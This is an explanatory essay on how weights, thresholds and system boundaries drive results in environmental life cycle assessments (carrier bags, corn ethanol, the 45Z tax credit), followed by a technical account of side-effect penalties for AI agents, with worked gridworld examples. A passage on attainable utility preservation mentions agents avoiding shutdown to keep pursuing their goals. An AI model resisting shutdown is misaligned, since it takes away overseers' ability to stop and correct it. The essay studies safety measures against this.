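The European Union's official Environmental Footprint method combines sixteen impact categories into a single score. The current version, 3.1, divides each category's score by a world total and applies weights that date from a 2018 consultation, according to *Normalisation, weighting, and integration* (2025), a European Commission working document for its technical advisers. *Life Cycle Assessment of the Athena X-ray Integral Field Unit* (Barret, Albouys and colleagues, 2024), a study of an instrument for a space telescope, lists the full set of weights. These come from version 3.0, but they match the Commission's figures for 3.1.

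| Impact category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 21.1% |
| Particulate matter | 9.0% |
| Water use | 8.5% |
| Fossil resource use | 8.3% |
| Land use | 7.9% |
| Mineral and metal use | 7.6% |
| Ozone depletion | 6.3% |
| Acidification | 6.2% |
| Ionizing radiation | 5.0% |
| Ozone formation near the ground | 4.8% |
| Eutrophication, land | 3.7% |
| Eutrophication, sea | 3.0% |
| Eutrophication, freshwater | 2.8% |
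| Human toxicity, cancer | 2.1% |
| Freshwater ecotoxicity | 1.9% |
| Human toxicity, other | 1.8% |

Climate change counts about ten times as much as cancer from toxic substances. Each weight is the product of two factors, one for how much the harm matters to the people consulted in 2018 and one for how robust the numbers are. The Commission grades robustness on the completeness and quality of the emissions data and the maturity of the impact model. Climate change does well and has a robustness factor of 0.87, while toxicity has the worst grade on all three criteria and a factor of 0.17. Without the robustness factors, climate change would count only about twice as much as cancer.

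Toxicity scores are discounted because they can be wrong by a wide margin, and with a large weight those errors could decide the result. When the Commission asked its advisers whether to drop the robustness factors behind this discount, eight opposed the idea and two supported it.

But a poorly measured harm can still be large. The toxicity categories get less weight in the single score partly because so little is known about them, so a designer who minimizes the score can easily lower it by moving harm into those categories. The lower weight makes sense for someone who reads a score once. It is much riskier when someone optimizes the score, because optimizing tends to shift harm into whichever categories are underweighted.

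The reference totals describe the world in 2010 and rest largely on European statistics, which the method's developers scaled up to the world by economic output where they lacked global data. For version 4.0, the Commission proposed updating most of the totals but expected to leave the one for ionizing radiation unchanged. It also proposed two new categories, one for the effect of land use on biodiversity and one for microplastics. The microplastics category might take some of the weight now given to the three toxicity categories, which together have less than 6 per cent.

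Raising a category's weight gives more importance only to the impacts that category measures. For example, according to the European Commission's guide to the categories, ionizing radiation covers the normal operation of nuclear plants but not accidents, so doubling its weight would not change how the method treats a reactor meltdown.

### The cotton bag

The Danish study of carrier bags became famous for a number that came from the worst-category rule. The "all indicators" figure is the highest number of reuses that any of the study's fifteen indicators requires. These are the results for the three bags that contain the most plant fibre from textile crops:

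| Bag | Reuses on climate alone | Reuses on all indicators | The same without ozone depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jute, plastic and cotton | 23 | 870 | 740 |
| Conventional cotton | 52 | 7,100 | 1,400 |
| Organic cotton | 149 | 20,000 | 3,800 |

For someone who shops once a week, 52 reuses take a year and 7,100 take 137 years.

Both figures for conventional cotton are useful. The cotton bag matches the plastic bag on climate after 52 reuses and is no worse in any category after 7,100. Between those points, replacing plastic with cotton shifts the burden, because it reduces the climate impact but increases at least one other. The larger number marks where burden shifting stops, but it doesn't measure how serious the shift is before then.

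The cotton bag's ozone depletion may not be very serious. The worst-category rule needs normalized scores, and Bisinella and colleagues in effect normalized them by dividing by the plastic bag's score. Making one conventional cotton bag causes ozone depletion equivalent to about 10 milligrams of the refrigerant CFC-11. Dividing that by the figure of 7,100 gives only about 1.4 micrograms for the plastic bag, which is so little that almost any amount divided by it looks enormous.

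Barret and colleagues provide a different reference, the average person's share of the world's impacts in 2010. The cotton bag's 3.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent are about 0.05 per cent of a person's yearly total, and its ozone depletion is about 0.02 per cent, so climate is the larger problem of the two by this measure. This is only a rough check, because the two studies don't use identical characterization factors, but it shows how much of the 7,100 comes from the choice of reference.

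The ozone figure also rests on a single data set for growing and processing cotton. This data set even affects the bag made of non-woven polypropylene, a heavier plastic, because cotton thread accounts for 72 per cent of the ozone depletion from its production. Bisinella and colleagues adjusted another doubtful result. Bleached paper had lower impacts than unbleached paper in several categories, which they considered unrealistic because bleaching is an extra step, so they raised the bleached paper's figures to match. But they left the cotton result in the headline column and explained in a footnote that it was due to ozone depletion alone.

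The figure of 20,000 reuses for organic cotton is also weak because it depends on an assumed crop yield and on counting two bags. The study assumed that organic farms produce 30 per cent less cotton per hectare, and the organic bag was slightly heavier, so one organic bag has a climate score 38 per cent higher than a conventional one. Counting two organic bags raised the difference to 177 per cent. When Bisinella and colleagues allowed fractions of a bag, the figures for organic cotton fell to 83 reuses on climate and 10,000 on all indicators.

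Kometsopha (2019), in *Breaking down the Danish study on the environmental impacts of grocery carrier*, objected that the study's method put cotton, especially organic cotton, at a disadvantage and that the study failed to mention this. The first objection is fair, but the second is too harsh, since the study did report how much its rounding rule mattered. Lifehacker called the 20,000 figure misleading even in context. Part of the problem is that readers mistake it for an overall score. Our World in Data (2026), for instance, describes the "all indicators" figure as a combined value, when it is the result for one category.

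The climate figures are better supported. Ekvall, Liptow and Miliutenko (2020), in *Single-use plastic bags and their alternatives*, reviewed seven other assessments for the United Nations Environment Programme and concluded that a cotton bag needs 50 to 150 uses to beat a single-use plastic bag on climate. The Danish figures of 52 and 149 nearly match the ends of that range.

Critics could also object that the Danish study left out litter. Single-use plastic bags do badly on litter but well on most other indicators. In one Spanish assessment that Ekvall and colleagues reviewed, the ranking on litter was roughly the reverse of the rankings on the other indicators. Bags make up a significant share of litter but a very small share of greenhouse gas emissions, which is an argument for giving litter a high weight.

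Including litter would not have changed the 7,100 figure, which comes from the category where cotton compares worst with plastic. A category where cotton compares well has no effect on it. But litter does matter to the study's conclusion that light plastic bags have the lowest impacts overall. In a weighted sum, litter could have counted in cotton's favour and, with a high enough weight, reversed that conclusion.

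### Priorities and thresholds for AI agents

The standard formula for side-effect penalties, R_spec − λ · d, is also a weighted sum. The weight λ sets how many points are subtracted for each unit of side effects, and a large enough gain on the task will always outweigh the penalty. In the robot and vase example, a λ of 2.5 made the robot take the detour, which earned two fewer points on the task than the straight path. If the difference had been five points, the robot would have broken the vase at the same λ. Some measures calculate d by averaging over many random extra goals, which adds a second sum inside the first.

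Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, used a priority order with slack instead. The agent's task comes first and avoiding side effects comes second. The slack, δ, is the most task reward that the agent may give up for the sake of the second objective:

best possible task reward − task reward of the chosen policy ≤ δ

Among the policies that satisfy this condition, the agent picks the one with the least harmful side effects. For the vase robot, a slack below 2 rules out the detour, so the robot breaks the vase. With a slack of 2, the robot takes the detour and avoids the vase.

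Slack is easier to set than λ because it is in the units of the task. A designer can allow a delivery to take two minutes longer without deciding what a vase is worth in minutes. The drawback is that the limit is the same for a cheap vase and a priceless one. The robot will use up all the slack if that is what it takes to prevent a trivial side effect, but it won't exceed the slack to prevent a terrible one. Putting the task first is reasonable when the worst outcome is a dirty rug, but if the robot could injure someone, preventing side effects should come first.

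Saisubramanian and colleagues studied agents that don't know in advance which actions have side effects. The agents learn a penalty for side effects after deployment, from human feedback or their own exploration. In simulations of pushing a box and driving a car, the agents reduced side effects, but each kind of feedback biased what they learned to avoid in a different way. An agent that learns from demonstrations, for example, may learn to treat anything the person didn't do as harmful.

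Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, also kept the task and the side effects as separate scores. They measured impact with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state according to how far it has been disturbed. Leaving aside the discount that reinforcement learning usually applies to later rewards, each step adds the change in Φ, so the total over a whole run is

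Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The intermediate terms cancel out, so an agent that opens a door and closes it behind itself incurs no net penalty, but an agent that leaves it open does incur one.

Vamplew and colleagues then compared several non-linear rules for choosing actions in small simulated tasks, such as carrying bottles that can break. Some of these rules use thresholds. For example, the agent might treat all actions that keep its impact below a certain level as equally safe, and choose the best of them for the task. As with a limit in an environmental assessment, no amount of task reward can make up for an impact above the threshold.

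The experiments also revealed a previously unreported problem with noisy estimates. A learning agent can only estimate the reward and impact of each action. A small error usually changes a weighted sum only slightly, but it can reverse a decision based on a threshold. If the limit is zero impact and the agent wrongly estimates a harmless detour at 0.01, it rejects the detour as unsafe. A threshold with some margin would reduce such mistakes, but it would also allow some actions with small real impacts.

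These methods improve how an agent balances its objectives, but both depend on something that already measures the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues use feedback or exploration to teach the agent its penalty, and the agent must also be able to perceive what separates harmful actions from harmless ones. Vamplew and colleagues use Φ, which has to include the thing at risk.

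## Where the system boundary is drawn

No choice of weights can bring back a harm that falls outside the system boundary. For corn ethanol, the position of the boundary decides whether the fuel looks better or worse than gasoline. Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, published figures that allow four comparisons of the same two fuels, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule:

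| What the analyst counts | Ethanol | Gasoline | Ethanol compared with gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning the fuel | 71 | 72 | 1% lower |
| Also producing it | 135 | 92 | 47% higher |
| Also the carbon that the corn absorbs | 74 | 92 | 20% lower |
| Also land-use change, spread over 30 years | 177 | 92 | 93% higher |

Corn ethanol and gasoline produce about the same emissions at the tailpipe. Ethanol's total is higher when the analyst adds emissions from the farm and the refinery, but lower after a credit for the carbon that the growing corn took from the air. Most earlier studies stopped there and reported a modest saving. The last row adds the emissions from forest and grassland that farmers around the world clear to replace the corn used for fuel.

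These rows differ in the life stages and market reactions they include. An analyst also has to decide how far up the supply chain to go, how to divide a burden between products made together, and which regions and years to cover.

### Distant suppliers

An ethanol plant needs steel tanks, the steelworks needs coal, and the coal mine needs trucks. Nobody can collect data from every supplier in such a chain, so analysts use a cut-off rule, such as ignoring any input that makes up less than 1 per cent of the product's mass. They therefore judge an input negligible before measuring its impacts. The formula h = C B A⁻¹ f includes every loop among the processes in A but leaves out any supplier with no column in A.

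The resulting gap is called the truncation error, and it can be large even when each missing supplier is small. Suppose a factory emits 10 units and each tier of suppliers emits 60 per cent as much as the tier it serves. The total is 10 + 6 + 3.6 + … = 25 units. An analyst who covers the factory and two tiers of suppliers counts 19.6 units and misses 22 per cent of the total. If each tier instead emits 80 per cent as much as the tier it serves, the same analyst misses 51 per cent.

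Analysts can estimate the missing part with input-output tables, which record how much each industry in an economy buys from every other. By combining these tables with each industry's emissions, they can add up the emissions from every tier of suppliers without a cut-off. Manfred Lenzen compared the two approaches in 2000 and concluded that the truncation error varies between products but can be around 50 per cent.

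Input-output tables have errors of their own because a single row may cover a whole industry. A dollar spent on table salt and a dollar spent on a rare catalyst may then count as the same purchase of chemicals. Many analysts therefore use process data for the main suppliers and the tables for the rest.

If truncation removes 30 per cent of the impact of both products, their ranking stays the same. It distorts the comparison more when one product causes most of its harm in use and the other in its supply chain. For example, a strict cut-off could understate the harm from the Swedish jet fuel made with wind power, whose worst effects came from the copper in the turbines.

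### Products made together

A corn ethanol plant also makes distillers' grains, which farmers feed to animals, so the analyst has to decide how much of the plant's emissions to assign to the fuel. Suppose a plant emits 100 units, and ethanol makes up half of its output by mass and 80 per cent by revenue. Allocating the emissions by mass assigns 50 units to ethanol, and allocating them by revenue assigns 80.

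ISO 14044 ranks a different method, displacement, higher. This method assigns all 100 units to ethanol, then subtracts the emissions from producing the feed that farmers no longer need to buy. If producing that feed would have emitted 15 units, ethanol's total is 85.

*Carbon intensity of corn ethanol in the United States* (Scully, Norris and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison in which the credit for real ethanol ranged from 8 to 24 grams per megajoule, depending on the method chosen. That 16-gram gap is nearly as large as the 18-gram saving in the third row of the table above. Even analysts who all use displacement can disagree, because the credit depends on which feed the grains replace. In the database that Scully and colleagues consulted, soybean meal has more than twice the carbon footprint of corn meal.

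Allocation can also leave emissions uncounted. If the ethanol maker allocates by mass and the feed seller by revenue, ethanol is assigned 50 of the 100 units of shared emissions and the feed is assigned 20. Neither product is assigned the remaining 30, although each company has used an accepted method.

### Shares and changes

Analysts draw different boundaries partly because they are answering different questions. An attributional assessment gives a product its share of the burdens that exist. A consequential assessment estimates how burdens change because of a decision:

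effect of the decision = emissions with it − emissions without it

Feng, Rubin and Babcock (2008), in *Greenhouse Gas Impacts of Ethanol from Iowa Corn*, applied both approaches to the same crop. In an ordinary life cycle analysis, they point out, it makes no difference whether the corn grew on idle land or on land that farmers were already cropping. In their "system-wide accounting", which is consequential, the source of the corn is critical:

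- If ethanol plants take corn that people would otherwise have used for food, and nobody replaces it, the farm emissions would have happened anyway. Ethanol then looks better than in the ordinary analysis.
- If farmers plough idle land, the soil releases carbon and stops absorbing more. Ethanol usually looks worse.
- If farmers grow corn instead of soybeans, ethanol gets a credit for the soybean emissions that no longer occur, but also a charge for the extra emissions of growing corn year after year without a break.

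The credit for soybeans depends on the region analyzed. With the boundary drawn around Iowa, Feng and colleagues found that ethanol emitted about 20 per cent less than gasoline. But people still want soybeans, and farmers elsewhere can grow them. When Feng and colleagues extended the boundary beyond the state, assuming that farming and land conversion caused the same emissions elsewhere as in Iowa, ethanol emitted more than gasoline.

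The main argument for consequential assessment is that a government deciding whether to promote ethanol needs to know what the policy will change, which it can't learn from a product's share of existing emissions. The main argument for attributional assessment is that it describes existing supply chains, which other people can check. Consequential results depend on predictions about a world that never happened, and those predictions can vary widely between economic models. Attributional shares also add up to the actual total if everyone uses the same rules, which makes them better suited to dividing responsibility among companies.

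### From Iowa corn to cleared forest

Direct land-use change occurs when a farmer converts land to grow a fuel crop. Indirect land-use change occurs when diverting crops to fuel raises prices and farmers elsewhere clear land to replace those crops. Searchinger and colleagues estimated both with a worldwide model of agriculture, assuming the United States made 56 billion litres more corn ethanol in 2016 than it otherwise would have.

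The extra ethanol used corn from 12.8 million hectares. Distillers' grains replaced about a third of the lost animal feed. Corn prices rose by 40 per cent, so people bought slightly less meat and dairy, and American corn exports fell by 62 per cent. Farmers in other countries made up much of the difference, and they needed more land per tonne because their yields were lower. In total, farmers brought 10.8 million hectares into cultivation, including 2.8 million in Brazil, 2.3 million in China and India, and 2.2 million in the United States. Each hectare released an average of 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

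Most of those emissions come soon after the clearing, while the savings from replacing gasoline arrive year by year. Searchinger and colleagues calculated that ethanol would need 167 years to pay back its carbon debt. The comparison with gasoline therefore depends on how many years of fuel production share the debt. Rescaling their figure of 104 grams for 30 years gives:

| Years that share the debt | Land-use change (g per MJ) | Ethanol's total (g per MJ) | Compared with gasoline |
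|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 156 | 230 | 150% higher |
| 30 | 104 | 177 | 93% higher |
| 100 | 31 | 105 | 14% higher |
| 167 | 19 | 92 | level |

Searchinger and colleagues chose 30 years because emissions cuts in that period are hard to achieve and important for avoiding irreversible damage, and because people usually see ethanol as a bridge to better technology. Corn ethanol would look much better over a century of production, but few people plan to use it for that long.

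The period raises another problem because suppliers change over time. In *The underrepresented role of prospective global supply chains*, Charalambous, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) planned an American hydrogen supply chain up to 2050, first with fixed emissions data and then with data that followed expected changes in technology. The fixed data overestimated emissions by up to 81 per cent. A narrow boundary in time can therefore overstate a technology's environmental impact, while cutting off suppliers usually understates it.

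Searchinger and colleagues also tested assumptions more favourable to ethanol. They halved the emissions per cleared hectare, assumed higher yields would supply a fifth of the replacement grain, and doubled ethanol's emissions saving, excluding land-use change, to 40 per cent. Ethanol would still take 34 years to offset the emissions from land-use change.

In the model, world meat consumption fell by 0.9 per cent and dairy consumption by 0.6 per cent, and about half of this effect reflected poorer diets in developing countries. Because producing less food causes fewer emissions, these worse diets improved ethanol's climate score. The wider boundary included this change, but it counted only as a benefit because no impact category covered hunger.

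### Fifteen years of argument

Later estimates of emissions from land-use change were mostly much lower. The 26 that Scully and colleagues collected fell from 104 grams per megajoule in 2008 to generally less than 10 by 2020. One reason is that newer models account for farmers getting more from existing fields, for instance by leaving less land fallow or growing two crops a year. Scully and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes two thirds of the growth in the world's harvested area between 2004–06 and 2010–12 to such intensification.

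They kept only estimates that met four criteria, including the use of a particular economic model and an allowance for intensification. They then added their own calculation and arrived at 3.9 grams for land-use change. Ethanol's total came to 51.4 grams, 46 per cent below gasoline's. POET, a large ethanol producer, funded the study.

In a published reply, *Comment on 'Carbon Intensity of corn ethanol in the United States'*, Spawn-Lee (2021) argued that the criteria had removed nearly all but the lowest estimates. The final figure was less than half the smallest peer-reviewed estimate of total land-use change in the sample. It also relied on a calculation in which American farmers added carbon to the soil by ploughing up pasture. Of the software's six comparable results, only this one showed a gain, because the underlying model assumed that farmers had cropped the pasture for the previous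 25 years, which left little carbon to lose.

Using different emission factors, Spawn-Lee obtained 14.7 grams and considered even that probably too low. Substituting 14.7 into Scully and colleagues' account gives a total of about 62 grams, still roughly a third below gasoline. Spawn-Lee's objection to the boundary may be more serious. Scully and colleagues combined an attributional account of farming with a consequential estimate of land-use change. They assumed that farmers would intensify production, which reduces land clearing, but apparently did not count the extra fertilizer that intensification requires.

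The team behind *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, which includes Spawn-Lee, used observed changes in American farmland instead of a model of the world economy. They attributed 38.7 grams per megajoule to land-use change and added fertilizer within the United States alone. The EPA had expected a small saving of 3.8 grams there, with nearly all the clearing abroad. The team then put their figure into three existing accounts of ethanol:

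| Account | Original result compared with gasoline | With the new figure for American land |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | 21% lower | 24% higher |
| California's fuel standard | 24% lower | 12.5% higher |
| GREET | 42% lower | 3% lower |

GREET is Argonne National Laboratory's widely used model of fuel emissions. The same figure reverses two of the conclusions but not the third, because the accounts also differ on farming, refining and land clearing abroad. The team acknowledge that such accounts need consistent boundaries and that their substitutions can't replace a full reanalysis. Spawn-Lee found much the same problem in the work of Scully and colleagues.

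The estimate of 38.7 grams depends on how much the ethanol mandate raised the price of corn. The team put the increase at 31 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 70. Alarcon Falconi, Kazemiparkouhi and colleagues (2022), in *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study*, objected that this figure relied on 2006–2010, the only five-year period since 2006 in which corn prices and ethanol demand rose together. Two of these critics had also worked on the study by Scully and colleagues. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) defended their analysis in *Reply to Falconi et al*.

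Harvests and oil prices also affect the price of corn, so the weak correlation in other years doesn't show that ethanol had no effect. But isolating the effect of one policy is hard. In an Oak Ridge National Laboratory fact sheet, Kline and Efroymson (2021) note that the area of American cropland also depends on weather, subsidies and payments for leaving land uncultivated. Ethanol production grew quickly from 2003 to 2010 partly because states banned the additive MTBE.

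*Indirect Effects Negate Global Climate Change Mitigation Potential* (Brandão, 2022), a consequential study from Sweden, reached a conclusion similar to the critics' in a different way. It traced the effects of making 15 billion gallons of corn ethanol a year, about the same amount as in the 2008 model. Distillers' grains are rich in protein, so they replace soybean meal. Soybean processors make meal and oil together, so lower demand for meal also reduces soybean oil production. Palm oil from Indonesia and Malaysia replaces the lost soybean oil.

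By this estimate, ethanol emits 105.1 grams per megajoule, 17 per cent more than gasoline. The net increase in cropland is only 3.8 million hectares, about a third of the 2008 estimate. Palm oil largely determines the result, and if the added emissions in Indonesia and Malaysia were a quarter lower, ethanol would roughly match gasoline. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a prediction about which oil replaces which.

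Models can also give different results because they classify land differently. Plevin, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Choices in land representation materially affect modeled biofuel carbon intensity estimates*, found that how a model classifies land, and which land it treats as unavailable for conversion, were among the strongest influences on ethanol's estimated carbon intensity.

The comparison between ethanol and gasoline has also changed because ethanol plants and farms have become more efficient. With the 2008 figures for all other emissions, ethanol was worse than gasoline if land-use change added more than about 18 grams. With the figures from Scully and colleagues, that threshold is about 48 grams. Most of the newer land-use estimates are well below it, but with the estimate of 38.7 grams for the United States alone, clearing land abroad would need to add only about 9 grams to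 reach it. The size of the land-use effect remains unsettled, but the evidence gives little support for assuming it is zero.

### A boundary set by Congress

The American clean fuel production credit now excludes emissions from indirect land-use change. The credit, known as 45Z after its section of the tax code, pays producers more for fuel with lower emissions. Congress amended it in July 2025 in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. For fuel produced after 31 December 2025, the emissions rate must "exclude any emissions attributed to indirect land use change", according to the Internal Revenue Service's *Section 45Z Clean Fuel Production Credit; Emissions Rates* (2026). A producer whose version of the official model still includes those emissions has to subtract them from the total.

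The proposed regulations, IRS's *Section 45Z Clean Fuel Production Credit* (2026), give the formula:

credit per gallon = base amount × (50 − emissions rate) ÷ 50

The emissions rate is in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per million British thermal units. Before an adjustment for inflation, the base amount is $1.00 for plants that meet certain wage and apprenticeship rules and $0.20 for others. The fraction is rounded to the nearest tenth, and fuel with a rate above 50 earns nothing.

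An imaginary plant meets the wage rules and makes ethanol that scores 48 grams per megajoule, including 6 for indirect land-use change. Multiplying by 1.055 converts 48 grams to a rate of 50.6, so the plant gets no credit. Without the 6 grams, the rate is 44.3, the fraction rounds to 0.1, and the plant earns 10 cents a gallon. Identical gallons from 31 December 2025 and the next day can therefore receive different credits, although they have the same effect on the world's forests.

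Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a group that monitors federal spending, objects that this lower standard makes corn ethanol eligible for the credit. That is true of some plants, but the exclusion alone does not guarantee a payment. GREET's 2020 average for corn ethanol was 53.6 grams per megajoule, including 7.4 for all land-use change. Removing the entire 7.4 leaves 46.2 grams per megajoule, or 48.7 kilograms per million Btu. That rate is under the limit, but the credit fraction rounds to zero, so an average plant would still have to cut its other emissions to receive a payment.

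Growth Energy (2026), an ethanol trade association, defends the exclusion by arguing that estimates of indirect land-use change are highly speculative. A producer also has no control over what farmers in Brazil do. Counting the effect may also achieve little. In *The social inefficiency of regulating indirect land use change due to biofuels*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2017) modelled a national fuel standard and found that counting indirect land-use change would have increased total emission cuts between 2007 and 2027 by only 1.3 to 2.6 per cent.

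Uncertainty is a weak argument for zero, however, when few published estimates are zero. The law also still counts some speculative effects that favour the fuels. By default, GREET credits ethanol for the feed that distillers' grains displace, which is a prediction about markets. Producers who make gas from manure can claim credit for the methane that the manure would otherwise have released. A new farm could choose the dirtiest way to store manure and then claim credit for avoiding it. Because of this risk, the IRS will not, for now, give farms that open after 8 September 2026 a credit based on their own practices. Designers of AI agents face a similar problem when they choose a baseline.

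The Clean Air Task Force's *Properly accounting for indirect land use change* (2024) argued that the 45Z credit had to include emissions from indirect land use change, because the credit used the Clean Air Act's definition of life cycle emissions. Congress has since amended the statute to exclude them, although the final regulations were still in their last stages in late September 2026, according to AgWired's *Ethanol Report on 45Z Opportunities* (2026).

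### Emissions moved through trade

National carbon accounts have a boundary too, usually the border. A territorial account counts the emissions released within a country, and governments use it for most climate targets. A consumption-based account follows the goods instead:

consumption-based emissions = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

The difference is large for a country that imports many of its manufactured goods. In 2021, British territorial emissions were roughly 430 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while government estimates of consumption-based emissions were about 700 million. Part of the gap comes from international aviation and shipping, which the territorial total leaves out. If a British steelworks closes and its customers buy the same steel from abroad, territorial emissions fall, but consumption-based emissions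 fall only if the foreign steel is cleaner.

Switching accounts would not solve the problem with ethanol. Brandão estimated how 15 billion gallons a year would change emissions in each region:

| Region | Change in yearly emissions (million tonnes CO₂ eq) |
|---|---|
| United States | −25.9 |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | +72.6 |
| Brazil and Argentina | −40.3 |
| Russia and Ukraine | +11.5 |
| Total | +18.0 |

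An American territorial account would show only the saving of 25.9 million tonnes. A consumption-based account would add the emissions from palm oil that Americans import, but not those from palm oil that people in other countries buy because less soybean oil is on the market. Those emissions would appear in the accounts of the buyers' countries, which had no part in the American decision. Both kinds of account are attributional, so they assign emissions to countries without showing which policy caused them.

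## How side-effect measures for AI agents define impact

A consequential assessment of ethanol compares the world with a fuel mandate to the world without one. Many side-effect measures for AI agents make a similar comparison, often after every action. To define such a measure, a designer chooses which changes count as impact and what situation to compare the result with. In the formula R_spec − λ · d(s, b), the first choice is the deviation measure d and the second is the baseline b.

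Researchers developed the best-known measures between 2018 and 2020, mostly in gridworlds, small environments in which an agent moves one square at a time. Gridworlds are far simpler than the environments where AI agents now work, but their simplicity lets researchers trace why an agent behaves as it does.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

A simple way to prevent lasting damage is to penalize an agent whenever it can no longer return to the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this penalty is the same however large the damage is. An agent that makes an omelette has to break some eggs. After that it can't return to the baseline state, so it already has the maximum penalty, and breaking one vase or a hundred adds nothing to it.

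Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the environment. A state is a complete description, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is intact. If nothing happens by chance, the reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = γ^N

N is the smallest number of steps from x to y, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, usually just below 1. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. Relative reachability is the average loss compared with the baseline:

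d(s; b) = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The maximum with zero means only losses count, so a state that becomes easier to reach does not make up for one that becomes harder to reach.

In an imaginary two-by-two grid, a robot stands at the top left and a vase at the top right. The robot breaks the vase if it enters that square. There are seven possible states, three with the vase intact and four with it broken. The table gives the reachability of each state after the robot stays where it is, moves down or moves right onto the vase.

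| State to reach | After staying | After moving down | After moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, robot top left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Vase intact, robot bottom left | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase intact, robot bottom right | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Vase broken, robot top left | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Vase broken, robot top right | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Vase broken, robot bottom right | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
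| Vase broken, robot bottom left | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

If the baseline is staying in place, moving down makes five states slightly harder to reach. The losses add up to 0.42, so the average over seven states is 0.06. Moving right breaks the vase and makes three states permanently unreachable, for a total loss of 2.71 and an average of 0.39. Setting γ to 1 removes the penalty for distance, so the penalty is zero for moving down and 3/7, or 0.43, for breaking the vase.

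Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back. Neither route is strictly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the simple reversibility penalty therefore took the short route, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one.

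### Random goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed counting attainable goals instead of reachable states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards. The agent does not pursue these extra goals. It uses them only to test whether an action would change what it could achieve. The formulas are:

penalty(s, a) = sum over all auxiliary rewards i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

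R_AUP(s, a) = R_spec(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted value of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for that reward. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The scale is usually the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a fraction of the total the agent could collect after waiting one step.

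The auxiliary rewards can be random numbers. Here are two invented ones for the vase world, which give the robot these points for each step that it spends in a state:

| State | First auxiliary reward | Second auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, robot top left | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Vase intact, robot bottom left | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Vase intact, robot bottom right | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Vase broken, robot top left | 0.5 | 0.2 |
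| Vase broken, robot top right | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Vase broken, robot bottom right | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Vase broken, robot bottom left | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With γ = 0.9, the robot's best possible totals from the starting position are:

| | Stay | Move down | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auxiliary reward | 7.27 | 7.85 | 5.07 |
| Second auxiliary reward | 7.30 | 6.90 | 7.44 |

Breaking the vase changes the first total by 2.20 and the second by 0.14. Dividing the sum of these changes by the scale, 14.56, gives a penalty of 0.16. Moving down changes the totals by 0.58 and 0.40, for a penalty of 0.07. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore more than twice as large, although neither reward was written with vases in mind.

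On its own, the second auxiliary reward would have misled the robot. That reward's best state has a broken vase, so breaking the vase changes its total less than moving down does. AUP works if most harmful actions affect most goals, so that a few odd goals don't matter. In their gridworlds, Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random rewards, but five were enough to keep a crate out of a corner. They take this as evidence that the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. If these values didn't, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of random rewards to find one that discouraged side effects.

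AUP also penalizes gains in attainable values. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that avoids shutdown can go on pursuing almost any goal, so its attainable values are higher than if it had done nothing, and a measure that counts only losses would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

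The scale makes λ easier to interpret. In these gridworlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and the agent can't collect any of the auxiliary rewards after that. The penalty for finishing therefore equals the whole scale. Finishing earns 1 point, so the net reward is 1 − λ, and an agent with a λ above 1 never finishes.

### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, began with a reason for caring about side effects at all: people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If it breaks the vase now, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore receives a bonus for keeping future tasks possible. Leaving out a factor for when the current task ends, the bonus is

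bonus(s) = β × average over all future tasks i of γ^Nᵢ

Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from state s, and β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. Each future task is to reach a goal state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

This bonus also rewards an agent for stopping people from using things up. If someone is about to eat a meal, future tasks that need the meal will soon be impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. Krakovna and colleagues solved this by adding an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. A future task counts as complete only when both agents have reached its goal, so the bonus uses the larger of their two step counts. If the real agent needs two steps and the reference agent needs five, the task contributes 0.9⁵, or 0.59, the same as if the real agent had done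 nothing. If the person would have eaten the meal had the agent done nothing, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent earns nothing by taking it away.

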